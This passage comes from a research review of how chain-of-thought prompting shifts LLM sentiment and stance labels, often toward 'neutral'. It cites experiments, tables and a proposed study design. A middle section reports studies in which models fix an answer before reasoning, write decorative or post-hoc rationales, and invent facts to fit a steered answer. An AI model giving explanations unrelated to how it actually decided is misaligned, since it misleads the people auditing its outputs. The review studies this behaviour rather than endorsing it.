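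- Strict reading: the model looks for explicit evidence when it reasons, so a stance that the text only implies becomes "unclear".
- Framing: a request for reasons signals that the case is hard, or that the answer will need defending, before the model has written any reasoning.
- Trained caution: developers reward models for being even-handed on contested subjects, and a request for reasons brings out that habit.
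- Prior expectations: the model relies on what answers to this kind of task usually look like, more than on the text in front of it.

### Putting the label first

Weighing and strict reading both work through the written rationale, so if either is the cause, the extra neutral answers should disappear when the model gives its label before the rationale. They should remain if the cause is framing, or if it is trained caution and the request alone is enough to trigger it. The prior expectations explanation could fit either result.

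The extra neutral answers remained on film reviews, and ChatGPT probably did not often put the explanation first anyway. Atreja and colleagues' program deleted everything after the word "explanation", so a response that opened with a headed explanation would usually have lost its label. But 98% of ChatGPT's responses to these prompts had a usable label.

Film reviews are not a contested subject, so framing fits this result better than caution that applies only to politics. Atreja and colleagues say the reasons for such shifts are unclear, but mention model architecture and training, including training on human feedback, as possible causes.

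The financial news test also included a label-first prompt, and there the request for reasons moved labels away from neutral. With the direct prompt, GPT-4.1 mislabeled neutral sentences as positive in about 14% of all sentences. Vamvourellis and Mehta found that this share rose to between 19% and 22% when they asked for reasons, whether the reasons came before or after the label. So a request for reasons can change GPT-4.1's labels before it writes any reasons, but not always toward neutral.

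Vamvourellis and Mehta speculate that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.1 on reasoning from models like o3-mini, which has the same positive bias. If so, asking for reasons may lead the model to imitate a style of answering it learned in training, and the direction of the shift would depend on that style. This is a looser version of the framing explanation, in which the request matters but doesn't necessarily signal that the case is hard.

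The rationale could still have contributed to the shift in Chuang's test, where the label came last. Nobody seems to have tested the same abortion tweets with the label first.

### Does the rationale decide the label?

The weighing and strict reading explanations also require the label to depend on what the rationale says. Researchers have tested this by altering rationales, by looking for the answer inside the model before it reasons, and by measuring which words influence the label. All three approaches suggest that the label often depends only weakly on the rationale in easy tasks, though none of the tests included a neutral label.

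Basu and Chakraborty removed one sentence of a rationale at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They also gave the model one sentence alone and checked whether it still reached the original answer. Some of their results for SST-2, the film reviews with two labels, are below.

| Model | Answer changed after removing one sentence | Original answer reached from one sentence alone |
|---|---|---|
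| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% |

Sentences in a rationale often repeat each other, so removing one may not change the answer even if the model relies on the rationale. For the review "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote several sentences that all pointed to "negative", and removing any one of them left plenty of support for that answer. Basu and Chakraborty call GPT-5.4's reasoning on this task decorative, but the test doesn't show whether the model ignored the rationale or had more of it than it needed.

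The o4-mini result is suspicious for a different reason. With two labels, a model guessing at random after each removal would change its answer only about half the time. A rate of 88% suggests that many of the altered prompts produced no readable label and that the scoring counted these cases as changes. The rate is therefore poor evidence that o4-mini's labels depend on every step of its reasoning.

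Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's final answer could be predicted before it began to reason. They gave five small open models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) four tasks with two possible answers each. One task, judging whether a social interaction was acceptable, is probably the closest to sentiment or stance classification. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it started to reason and used a probe, a simple linear measure of that activity, to predict the answer.

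The probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the social task, AUC was above 0.99 for all five models. On a logic task, where reasoning improved accuracy the most, it was between 0.69 and 0.88. Most of the models' social judgments were apparently determined before they wrote anything, while their answers to logic problems depended more on the reasoning.

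Cox and colleagues also replaced rationales with three dots, which changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Changes were more common when they instead supplied a rationale with a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On a task about spotting anachronisms, these mistaken rationales changed more than half of every model's answers. A model may therefore follow a supplied rationale even when its answer didn't depend on the one it wrote.

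A model's answer can also shape its rationale. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity toward the wrong answer, the model sometimes invented facts to support that answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A rationale that ends in "the stance is unclear" could likewise be a justification for a neutral answer the model was already going to give.

These findings are compatible with framing. The researchers took their measurement at the colon after "Let's think step by step", so the model had already processed the phrase. The request for reasoning may therefore have influenced an answer that was in place before the reasoning started.

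An older study measured how much individual words influence the label. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on 50 SST reviews and three other sets of questions. A model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers $x_i$. One of their measures multiplies these numbers by the rate at which the label's score $f$ changes with them:

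$$s_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

A large value, positive or negative, means that a small change to the word would change the label's score a lot. The prompts contained eight solved examples, with or without reasoning. In all four sets, the words the researchers had marked as relevant influenced the label less when the examples included reasoning. Wu and colleagues suggest that influence spreads over more words when the prompt and response are longer.

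This could look like support for prior expectations, since the label depended less on the review's own words. But the measure treats the rationale as fixed. If the word "dull" leads the model to write "the reviewer was bored", and that sentence leads to "negative", the formula misses the effect of "dull" on the sentence. Accuracy on the reviews also rose from 50% to 64% with reasoning, so the weaker direct influence did no obvious harm. (That is a gain of only seven reviews, and 50% is what guessing would give.)

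### Weighing points on both sides

If weighing reasons for both labels leads the model to "neutral", the extra neutral answers should occur mostly on texts that contain reasons for both, or on subjects where the model can supply the missing side. A tweet rarely has room for both sides, but a model classifying a tweet about abortion could list arguments that the tweet doesn't mention.

Rationales seem to matter more when the evidence conflicts. Basu and Chakraborty wrote 100 texts with a single cue and 100 with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, and repeated the sentence-removal test on them.

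| Model | Answer changed, single cue | Answer changed, conflicting cues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 30% |

This is the best evidence for weighing, because labels change with the rationale on the kind of text where weighing should occur. It doesn't show that weighing leads to "neutral", since a model that weighs two cues could just as well favor one of them.

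A model can also reason without reaching a decision. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of argumentation tests, describes a case where Qwen3-32B was asked to identify the fallacy in a text. It considered several candidates without settling on the correct one, an appeal to emotion, and stopped while considering an irrelevant one. In a sentiment task, a rationale like this could end in "mixed" or "unclear". The paper also describes a model that tended to choose the middle label, and interprets this as an inclination toward the "safe" option.

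Asking a model to review its own label has a similar effect in some datasets. When Beck and colleagues tried this on German Covid-19 tweets, results improved by 15.9 points on neutral tweets and got worse on tweets that took a side. The labels that take a side also lost F1 on the American Covid-19 tweets and the SemEval tweets. But on tweets about company mergers, the only significant loss was on the noncommittal label, and the labels that take a side gained slightly. These results don't show whether the shifts toward neutral came from weighing considerations or from requiring stronger evidence.

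### Demanding explicit evidence

Strict reading predicts extra neutral answers mainly for texts that imply a stance without stating it. Suppose the target is a plan to close Main Street to cars on weekends, and someone writes this tweet:

> First Saturday with no traffic on Main Street. My kids could hear the birds!

Most readers would label it "favor". The writer mentions a pleasant result of the closure and ends with an exclamation mark. A model answering directly would probably choose the same label. But a strict rationale might go like this:

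1. The tweet reports that there was no traffic on Main Street.
2. It says that the writer's children could hear birds.
3. It doesn't mention the plan or say whether the closure should continue.
4. The writer's stance on the plan is therefore unclear.

The first three steps are true. The fourth is wrong only because it requires an explicit statement, while annotators are usually asked to judge what a reader can infer. The model could fix it by adding the premise that people who enjoy the effects of a policy usually support it.

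If the model were weighing both sides, it would give a different rationale for the same tweet. It might note that the writer enjoyed the quiet, add that shops could lose customers, and conclude that there are arguments for and against. The label would still be neutral, but the error would be adding a consideration the writer never raised, rather than leaving out an inference as in the strict version. Reading the rationales for wrong neutral answers would therefore be an easy way to compare the two explanations, although the rationale may not be the real cause of the label.

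The wording of the label can encourage strict reading. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* defines "neutral" to include texts that are "too ambiguous to label as favor or against". That is a sensible instruction for human annotators, but a model that reasons at length can find ambiguity in almost any short tweet. Chuang's label "neutral-or-unclear" could have had the same effect.

There is good evidence, however, that reasoning doesn't always make models stricter. *When to Call an LLM* (2026) tested emotion recognition on two dialogue datasets, MELD and IEMOCAP, and found that chain-of-thought prompting gave fewer neutral answers than few-shot prompting on both. On MELD, where neutral is the most common label, the error rate on neutral lines rose from 16.9% to 52.5%, mostly because the model labeled them as joy.

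The researchers first suspected that scenes with many speakers confused the model, but the data didn't support this. The comparison prompt was few-shot, so its solved examples may have taught the model when to answer "neutral". Even so, a model that required explicit evidence of emotion shouldn't have labeled so many neutral lines as joyful.

### Caution from training

Developers usually turn a language model, called a base model at this stage, into an assistant in two steps, as *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) explains. In instruction tuning, they train the model on prompts paired with good responses. In preference training, people compare responses, and developers train a second model to predict their choices, then adjust the assistant to produce responses that the second model scores highly. If people favor balanced answers to political questions, the assistant learns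 to give them.

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) measured how often assistants decline to take a side. They tested five models on questions that people disagree about, each with two possible stances. Neutrality is the percentage of responses, such as "both" or "debatable", that choose neither stance. In the main test, the prompts offered a neutral option and asked for a justification. A second test asked GPT-4o the questions without mentioning a neutral option.

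In a third test, the model judged an answer in favor of each stance, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. Neutrality was the share of ties. The table gives GPT-4o's neutrality.

| Questions | No neutral option mentioned | Neutral option offered | Judging two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | 89% | 97% | 22% |
| Public controversies | 78% | 94% | 18% |
| Conflicting evidence online | 31% | 85% | 3% |
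| Unsolved questions | 31% | 80% | 2% |
| Who or what caused an event | 3% | 22% | 2% |

GPT-4o was very neutral about public controversies, as you would expect if training had made it cautious. But it was slightly more neutral about harmless matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. If training is the cause, it seems to have taught the model to be even-handed about opinions in general, which could also affect how it classifies film reviews.

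Offering a neutral option raised neutrality by 54 points on questions with conflicting evidence online. The size of any shift toward neutral from reasoning probably also depends on whether one is offered.

The judging results don't fit the weighing explanation well. The judge saw an argument for each side and was prompted to compare them before giving a verdict. If laying out both sides were enough to produce a neutral answer, ties should have been common. Llama 3.1 70B declared a tie on only 0.3% of the public controversies, although it had answered 94% of the same questions neutrally. But a judge may be deciding which answer is better written, so a low rate of ties doesn't prove that the model has taken a side on the question.

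One of GPT-4o's responses also suggests that a model can take a neutral position before giving any reasons. Asked whether people should become vegetarian, GPT-4o first called the question "complex and multifaceted, with strong arguments on both sides", and only then listed the arguments. That looks more like a learned way of answering than a conclusion drawn from the arguments, but it is a single example.

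The main weakness of this evidence is that Radharapu and colleagues asked models for their own views. Deciding whether someone else's tweet supports abortion rights is a different task, and a cautious model could do it without revealing any opinion. They also didn't test any base models, so they can't show that training created the neutrality.

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison. They showed models politicians' posts and asked, in five different wordings, whether the model supported or opposed the position in each post. The model could also answer "neutral" or "not sure", and had to justify its answer briefly. The table shows the share of neutral answers.

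| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

The share rose in all three families, which is the most direct support so far for trained caution. Osman and colleagues suggest that the rise may reflect developers' efforts to make models more politically neutral. But this test, too, concerns a model's own stance, and because every prompt asked for a justification, it doesn't show whether asking for one adds to the effect.

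Training can also make models more partisan. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), three base models scored near the political center on survey questions, while their trained versions answered much like strong Democrats. The base models were near the center because they gave a roughly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, not because they were neutral on each question. Both findings could hold if training makes models choose "neutral" more often when a prompt offers it and makes their other answers more consistent.

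Caution also depends on the type of question. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) reports that GPT-4 presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers about political opinions but gave plain factual answers to 88.6% of questions about voting. Sentiment and stance tasks should prompt less caution because they are factual in form: they ask what a text expresses. But a request for reasons might make the task look more like a question about opinions. Trained caution and framing would then both push the model toward "neutral", and it would be hard to tell which caused the shift.

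### Relying on expectations about the task

Models are exposed to many examples of classification in training. A model may have learned from them that certain labels are common and that certain kinds of reasoning accompany those labels. Chain-of-thought prompting might then lead it to produce that reasoning and the associated label, regardless of the text being classified.

Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, tested this on two subjective tasks, identifying emotions in social media comments and moral values in posts. Their prompts contained up to 15 examples with reasoning written by an expert. They shuffled the labels, the reasoning or both in some versions, so that the examples no longer made sense. A model that learned from the examples should have answered very differently when they were shuffled.

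The larger models mostly didn't rely on the reasoning in their examples. LLaMA-3 and the GPT models gave answers with proper examples that were closer to their answers with shuffled examples than to the human labels. Smaller models changed their answers more when the reasoning was shuffled. Adding reasoning to the prompt also considerably improved the smallest model's results on emotions, but did little for the best models.

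Reviewers judged most of GPT-4o mini's rationales reasonable even when the examples were shuffled. On the emotion task, the share was 95% with proper examples and 89% with shuffled ones. On the moral task, it fell from 99% to 81%, and the labels followed from the rationales in only 48% of the shuffled cases. A plausible rationale is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the examples.

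Prior expectations would explain why the direction of the shift varies so much. A model's prior expectations might be that tweets about abortion are unclear, company news is good and dialogue is cheerful. But this explanation is weak because one can propose a suitable expectation after seeing any result. Chochlakis and colleagues used tasks with no neutral label and random samples of only 100 texts each, so their results don't show which labels these expectations favor in sentiment or stance classification.

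Adding reasons to the examples did help Vicuna with stance classification, so either prior expectations are weaker for that task or Vicuna is small enough to learn from its prompt.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A useful experiment would give the same texts to the same models and vary only the request for reasons and what comes before the label. It needs seven versions of the prompt:

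1. A direct prompt.
2. A prompt that asks for the label first and an explanation afterward.
3. A step-by-step prompt, after which the model writes its own rationale and then a label.
4. The same step-by-step prompt, with dots in place of the rationale.
5. The same prompt with a supplied rationale that draws the correct inference from the text.
6. The same prompt with a supplied rationale that lists points on both sides.
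7. The same prompt with a supplied rationale that repeats only what the text states and notes that it names no stance.

The supplied rationales show how each kind of reasoning can affect the model's answer. If the two-sided rationale produces many neutral answers and the literal one doesn't, weighing both sides becomes a more likely explanation than strict reading. The model's self-written rationales are still necessary, because a model can follow a bad rationale that it would never have written.

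Half of the texts should concern contested subjects, such as abortion, and half harmless ones, such as pizza toppings. The two halves should match in length, in how openly they state a stance, and in the share of neutral gold labels. Each model should have a base version and a preference-trained version. The next table shows what each explanation predicts for the extra neutral answers, those beyond the number the direct prompt produces.

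| Explanation | Label first | Dots instead of a rationale | Harmless subjects | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Disappear | Disappear | Remain if there are two sides | Remain |
| Strict reading | Disappear | Disappear | Remain if the stance is implied | Remain |
| Framing | Remain | Remain | Remain | May shrink |
| Trained caution | Remain | Remain | Shrink | Disappear |
| Prior expectations | Could go either way | Mostly remain | Depend on the expected label | Could change direction |

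The explanation based on prior expectations needs one more test because it is compatible with so many outcomes. The researchers could run the direct and step-by-step prompts with the text left blank. Suppose the step-by-step prompt makes "neutral" more likely for a missing text about abortion but "positive" more likely for a missing financial headline. If real texts shift in the same directions, prior expectations would explain a good part of the effect. A blank text is itself a reason to answer "unclear", so the difference between subjects matters more than the overall share of "neutral" answers.

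The label definitions, their order and the layout should be identical in every version, because differences in them could distort the results. Base models often fail to follow formatting instructions, so it would be better to compare the probabilities each model assigns to the three labels than to search its text for an answer. Preference training usually follows instruction tuning, so a difference between the base and final versions could come from either step. Models with a published intermediate version would help separate the two effects.

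With 400 texts on each kind of subject, a difference of 10 percentage points between two prompts would be nearly three standard errors, even if the analysis ignored that both prompts label the same texts. Testing seven prompts on two kinds of subject with two versions of one model would require 11,200 labels, about 3% of the number that Atreja and colleagues collected.

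## Does reasoning have similar side effects on other tasks?

Reasoning can make noncommittal answers more or less common. "Let's think step by step" made one OpenAI model choose "unknown" much less often on questions about stereotypes, but it made a later OpenAI model choose "neutral" much more often on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The instruction can therefore change which answers a model tends to give, which can raise or lower its score even if the model gets no better at telling the cases apart.

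### Questions where "unknown" is correct

In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested the phrase "Let's think step by step" on three benchmarks about social stereotypes. One question mentions a Mormon man and a Hindu man who were talking about their families, then asks which of them has more than one wife. The options are the two men and "Not enough info". The correct answer is "Not enough info", because the question includes no information about how many wives either man has.

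The correct answer to every question in the test is "unknown". The question above comes from BBQ, and the researchers used only BBQ's ambiguous questions, leaving out those whose text gives the answer. The other two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, contain pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. The researchers asked which sentence was more accurate and added an "unknown" option. They also shuffled the options and varied the wording of "unknown" so that a model's tendency to favor a position or word would not distort the results.

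The table shows how often three versions of GPT-3 chose "unknown", first with a direct prompt and then with the step-by-step instruction. The researchers used two slightly different prompt formats.

| Benchmark | Format | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | A | 21% → 24% | 78% → 53% | 60% → 62% |
| CrowS-Pairs | B | 52% → 23% | 76% → 53% | 73% → 77% |
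| StereoSet | A | 23% → 17% | 60% → 39% | 49% → 40% |
| StereoSet | B | 48% → 17% | 63% → 39% | 55% → 52% |
| BBQ | A | 11% → 13% | 55% → 47% | 89% → 89% |
| BBQ | B | 20% → 15% | 56% → 51% | 71% → 88% |

With the instruction, text-davinci-002 chose "unknown" less often in all six comparisons, by 17.5 points on average. The same model's arithmetic had improved greatly in the experiments by Kojima and colleagues. For text-davinci-003, the average rose by 2 points, but it would have fallen by about a point without the last comparison, where the direct prompt did unusually badly.

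The rationales often added information that the question lacked. For the question about the two men, the model wrote that Mormonism allows polygamy and chose the Mormon man. Shaikh and colleagues read 150 cases in which the instruction changed text-davinci-002's answer from acceptable to biased, and found invented, stereotyped details in 37% of the rationales. A model that read strictly would have required explicit evidence and kept the answer "unknown".

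Unclear instructions don't explain the shift. The researchers also tried a prompt that told the model to choose "unknown" when it lacked information. With that prompt, text-davinci-002 chose "unknown" 98% to 99% of the time when it answered directly, but only 83% to 90% after reasoning. For text-davinci-003, the rate fell by only about one percentage point.

Shaikh and colleagues describe text-davinci-003 as the same underlying model as text-davinci-002 with improved reinforcement learning, so that training probably accounts for the difference between them. This fits the idea that training for caution affects what a request for reasoning does. The protection didn't extend to 200 openly harmful requests, where text-davinci-003 discouraged the harmful behavior 78% of the time with the direct prompt and 25% with the instruction.

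Later results on BBQ are mixed. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason scored 84.3% with reasoning and 26.1% without it, apparently on the ambiguous questions. If so, the model answered "unknown" much more often with reasoning. But 26.1% is worse than random guessing among three options, so suppressing the reasoning may have disrupted the model in other ways.

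*Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) reports that reasoning models beat ordinary models on questions whose text gives the answer, but that their advantage shrinks on ambiguous questions. This could happen if reasoning makes models more likely to commit to an answer. But the study compares different models, so other differences in their training could also explain the pattern.

### Whether one sentence follows from another

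The closest parallel to the abortion tweets comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2023) gave models two short texts and asked whether the second was true, false or neutral given the first. The prompt defined "neutral" as "you can't tell if it's true or false".

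The pairs were easy for people, whose majority answers matched the expected label 97.55% of the time. They involved four kinds of change from the first text to the second:

- "Someone" or "something" replaces a more specific phrase, so "Mary lent him money" becomes "Someone lent him money".
- A broader or narrower term replaces another in a way that keeps the sentence true, so "blue and purple pansies" becomes "pansies".
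- The second text adds or changes something in a way that the first doesn't support, so "a dress" becomes "a long dress".
- A word such as "allegedly" disappears.

The researchers also put the first text after phrases that confirm it, such as "We are happy that", and phrases that leave open whether it is true, such as "I hope". Hoping for something doesn't mean it happened, so the correct answer after the second kind of phrase is always "neutral". The table shows how often gpt-3.5-turbo, the model in Chuang's test, answered "neutral".

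| Change | First text | Correct answer | Direct | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone" or "something" | Alone | True | 34% | 90% |
| "Someone" or "something" | Confirmed | True | 23% | 91% |
| "Someone" or "something" | Left open | Neutral | 40% | 99% |
| Valid change of term | Alone | True | 51% | 53% |
| Valid change of term | Confirmed | True | 37% | 70% |
| Valid change of term | Left open | Neutral | 30% | 78% |
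| Unsupported change | Alone | Neutral | 42% | 53% |
| Unsupported change | Confirmed | Neutral | 29% | 56% |
| Unsupported change | Left open | Neutral | 22% | 58% |
| "Allegedly" disappears | Alone | Neutral | 9% | 47% |
| "Allegedly" disappears | Confirmed | Neutral | 8% | 52% |

Neutral answers became more common in all eleven sets, rising from 30% to 68% on average. The average increase was 37 points in the seven sets where "neutral" is correct and 40 points in the four where it is wrong. So the instruction made the model answer "neutral" more often but did not make it better at recognizing when that answer was right.

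Average accuracy still rose, from 37% to 48%, because the correct answer in most of the sets is "neutral". In the four sets where the correct answer is "true", accuracy fell from 56% to 21%. With seven "true" sets and four "neutral" ones, and the same average accuracy for each kind, overall accuracy would have fallen from 45% to 37%. A program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 64% on the actual test, higher than the model scored with either prompt.

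This comparison is also somewhat cleaner than Chuang's. To create the step-by-step prompt, the researchers removed "Reply in one word", added the phrase at the end, and used a second call to get the label, but kept the three labels in the same order. They also tried two rewordings of the direct prompt, and with these the model correctly answered "true" for 67% and 62% of the plain "someone" pairs. It therefore answered "neutral" for at most 38% of them, so an ordinary change of wording probably wouldn't produce a 90% "neutral" rate.

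Basmov and colleagues read 55 of the rationales. Many seem to reflect a strict reading of the text. The model wrote, for example, that "Someone lent him money" doesn't follow from "Mary lent him money" because "someone" could be a different person. It also sometimes checked the inference backwards, testing whether the second text implied the first. For a text in which a deputy headmaster told a student to remove a crucifix, its rationale was that "told her to do something" doesn't specify what she had to do.

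About half of the rationales were wrong and led to a wrong label, and another 24% were wrong but led to a correct one. In the sampled cases where a phrase such as "I hope" made "neutral" correct, the model never reached that answer by noticing the phrase. Its 99% score on one of those sets is therefore weak evidence that it understands hopes.

The researchers tried the step-by-step instruction only on gpt-3.5-turbo. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 got every plain "someone" pair right with the direct prompt, so the most dramatic errors may be specific to the older model.

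### Questions that have no answer

Reasoning models seem to have the opposite problem with unanswerable questions, such as a math problem that leaves out a necessary number. They seem to give an answer when they should abstain, which means saying that the question has no answer or that the information is insufficient. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than the instruction-tuned models they were built on, even in math and science. When the models could reason for longer, their accuracy improved, but their abstention stayed the same on one dataset and got worse on another.

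The models often wrote rationales that expressed doubt but gave a definite answer anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise found that reasoning models could recognize the flaws in unanswerable questions but often failed to abstain. This may be because developers train these models largely on problems with definite answers, so training usually rewards committing to one.

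This difference comes from training, not from a phrase in the prompt, and abstaining from a math problem isn't the same as labeling a tweet neutral. But it is a reason to doubt that today's reasoning models share gpt-3.5-turbo's tendency. o3-mini, the only reasoning model in the financial news test, gave the fewest neutral answers.

### Gains and losses by type of task

Most tests of chain-of-thought prompting measure accuracy and don't track which answers became more common. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct prompting from 110 papers. Reasoning raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve by manipulating symbols), 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, including text classification and natural language inference, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning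 and 56.1 without.

The researchers also ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models. The table gives average accuracy with zero-shot prompts. "Soft reasoning" covers questions in ordinary language that require more than a simple inference, such as murder mysteries.

| Type of task | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
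| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

Even the gain on knowledge questions came largely from math. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions with an equals sign in the text or the response.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models write a plan, such as a short program, and then answer at once, work through the plan in words, or pass it to software to run. Carrying out the steps usually accounted for more than half of the gain, and the software did this better than the model. Labeling a film review involves hardly any such steps, so reasoning has less to improve.

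A small average change for a type of task can also hide large changes in individual models. On one soft-reasoning dataset, which involves assigning people to teams, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 17 points from reasoning and Phi-3 Small lost 14.

Reasoning can help even when a task has a noncommittal option. In FOLIO, one of the 20 datasets, models use logic to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. Reasoning raised average accuracy there from 58.1% to 64.7%, and only one of the 14 models did worse. Reasoning helps more on FOLIO perhaps because logic determines when "unknown" is right, while deciding whether a tweet reveals a stance takes judgment.

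Some tasks do get much worse. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for them by choosing tasks on which people do worse when they think in words. Three of the six they tried produced large losses:

- Artificial grammar: the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and decides whether a new string follows them too.
- Faces: the model sees a face and picks the same person from five similar pictures.
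- Exceptions: the model learns labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds. One feature predicts the label 80% of the time, while the license plate identifies each vehicle.

Each cell gives the result without reasoning first, then with it.

| Model | Grammar, accuracy | Faces, accuracy | Exceptions, rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% → 64.4% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% → 62.7% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 2.4 → 5.5 |
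| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% → 67.7% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 2.3 → 6.4 |

The largest loss on the grammar task, 36.3 points, comes from comparing the reasoning model o1-preview with GPT-4o. Other differences between the two models may have contributed to it.

The vehicle task shows a change in preference that has nothing to do with neutral answers. When GPT-4o reasoned, it stopped improving at about eight correct vehicles out of ten, the number that fit the general rule. It had seen the correct label for every license plate but kept relying on the rule. When the researchers firmly told it to match license plates, it did as well with reasoning as without.

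Reasoning had mixed effects on the other three tasks. In one, the model had to say whether two statements from natural language inference data contradicted each other, with no neutral option. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 94% on one set of pairs but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73% to 68%. In another task, choosing the best of four apartments, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest version, partly because the model often failed to return an answer after reasoning.

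Liu and colleagues deliberately looked for failures, so their results show that reasoning can do serious harm but not how often it does.

### Newer models

The phrase matters less now that many models reason without it. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 198 difficult science questions, repeating each question 25 times per prompt. Compared with a prompt that forbade explanation, "Think step by step" raised the average accuracy of non-reasoning models by 4.4 points (GPT-4o mini) to 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Among reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 3. The reasoning models also took 20% to 80% longer to respond.

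Meincke and colleagues asked each question 25 times and found a decline that the averages don't show. With reasoning, the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's share fell by 13.1. They conclude that reasoning can help with hard questions while introducing errors on easy ones. Many sentiment items are easy for current models, so reasoning could introduce errors there too, although the study didn't test this.

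Results from 2026 are still mixed. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on letters and strings, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off in one comparison, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on four easy tasks. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking worsened performance on some kinds of trick question but improved it on questions about social intent, where a model has to look past the literal meaning. The improvement on social intent is some evidence against a general tendency toward strict reading in newer models, since inferring a stance often requires the same skill.

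A reasoning model can also reach the right answer and then change it. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut rationales off at each line break and added a sentence that made the model answer immediately. This showed when each model first reached the correct answer and whether it kept it. The table gives accuracy for two models on science questions (GPQA) and competition mathematics (AIME).

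| Model | Questions | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3 | AIME | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1 | AIME | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

On 20% to 33% of the questions, the model reached the correct answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. Full reasoning was still much better than none, and stopping at the ideal point would require already knowing the answer. The last column is somewhat inflated for GPQA, because a model that switches between a few options will sometimes land on the right one by luck. Luck is less likely on AIME, where the answers are whole numbers, yet the losses there were larger.

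Shorter reasoning didn't solve the problem. In tests with images, Caldarella and colleagues stopped each model once its answer had stayed the same for five steps. This roughly halved the length of the reasoning, but the share of questions on which a model lost a correct answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4%.

The same method could test what happens in sentiment and stance classification. If a model first labels a film review "positive" but ends with "neutral", cutting the rationale off after each sentence would show where the label changed.

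## How can one ask for reasons without losing accuracy?

The safest way is to get the label from a prompt that doesn't mention reasons, then ask for an explanation in a separate call. If the reasoning has to come first, prompts that tell the model how to reason usually do better than a bare step-by-step instruction. But they cost more to run, and some of their gains over a direct prompt disappear when measured by accuracy instead of F1.

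### Cheap changes to the prompt

Asking for the label alone takes the least computation and avoids any shift in the labels that reasoning causes. Someone who needs reasons, perhaps to audit the labels, can store each label and then ask the model to explain it in a separate call. The call should be separate because ChatGPT's neutral answers to film reviews nearly tripled when a single prompt asked for a label and then an explanation. Even then, the model may invent a justification that had nothing to do with its choice.

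A direct prompt can also produce too many neutral answers. On Chuang's abortion tweets, adding three solved examples cut the share of neutral answers from 56% to 35%.

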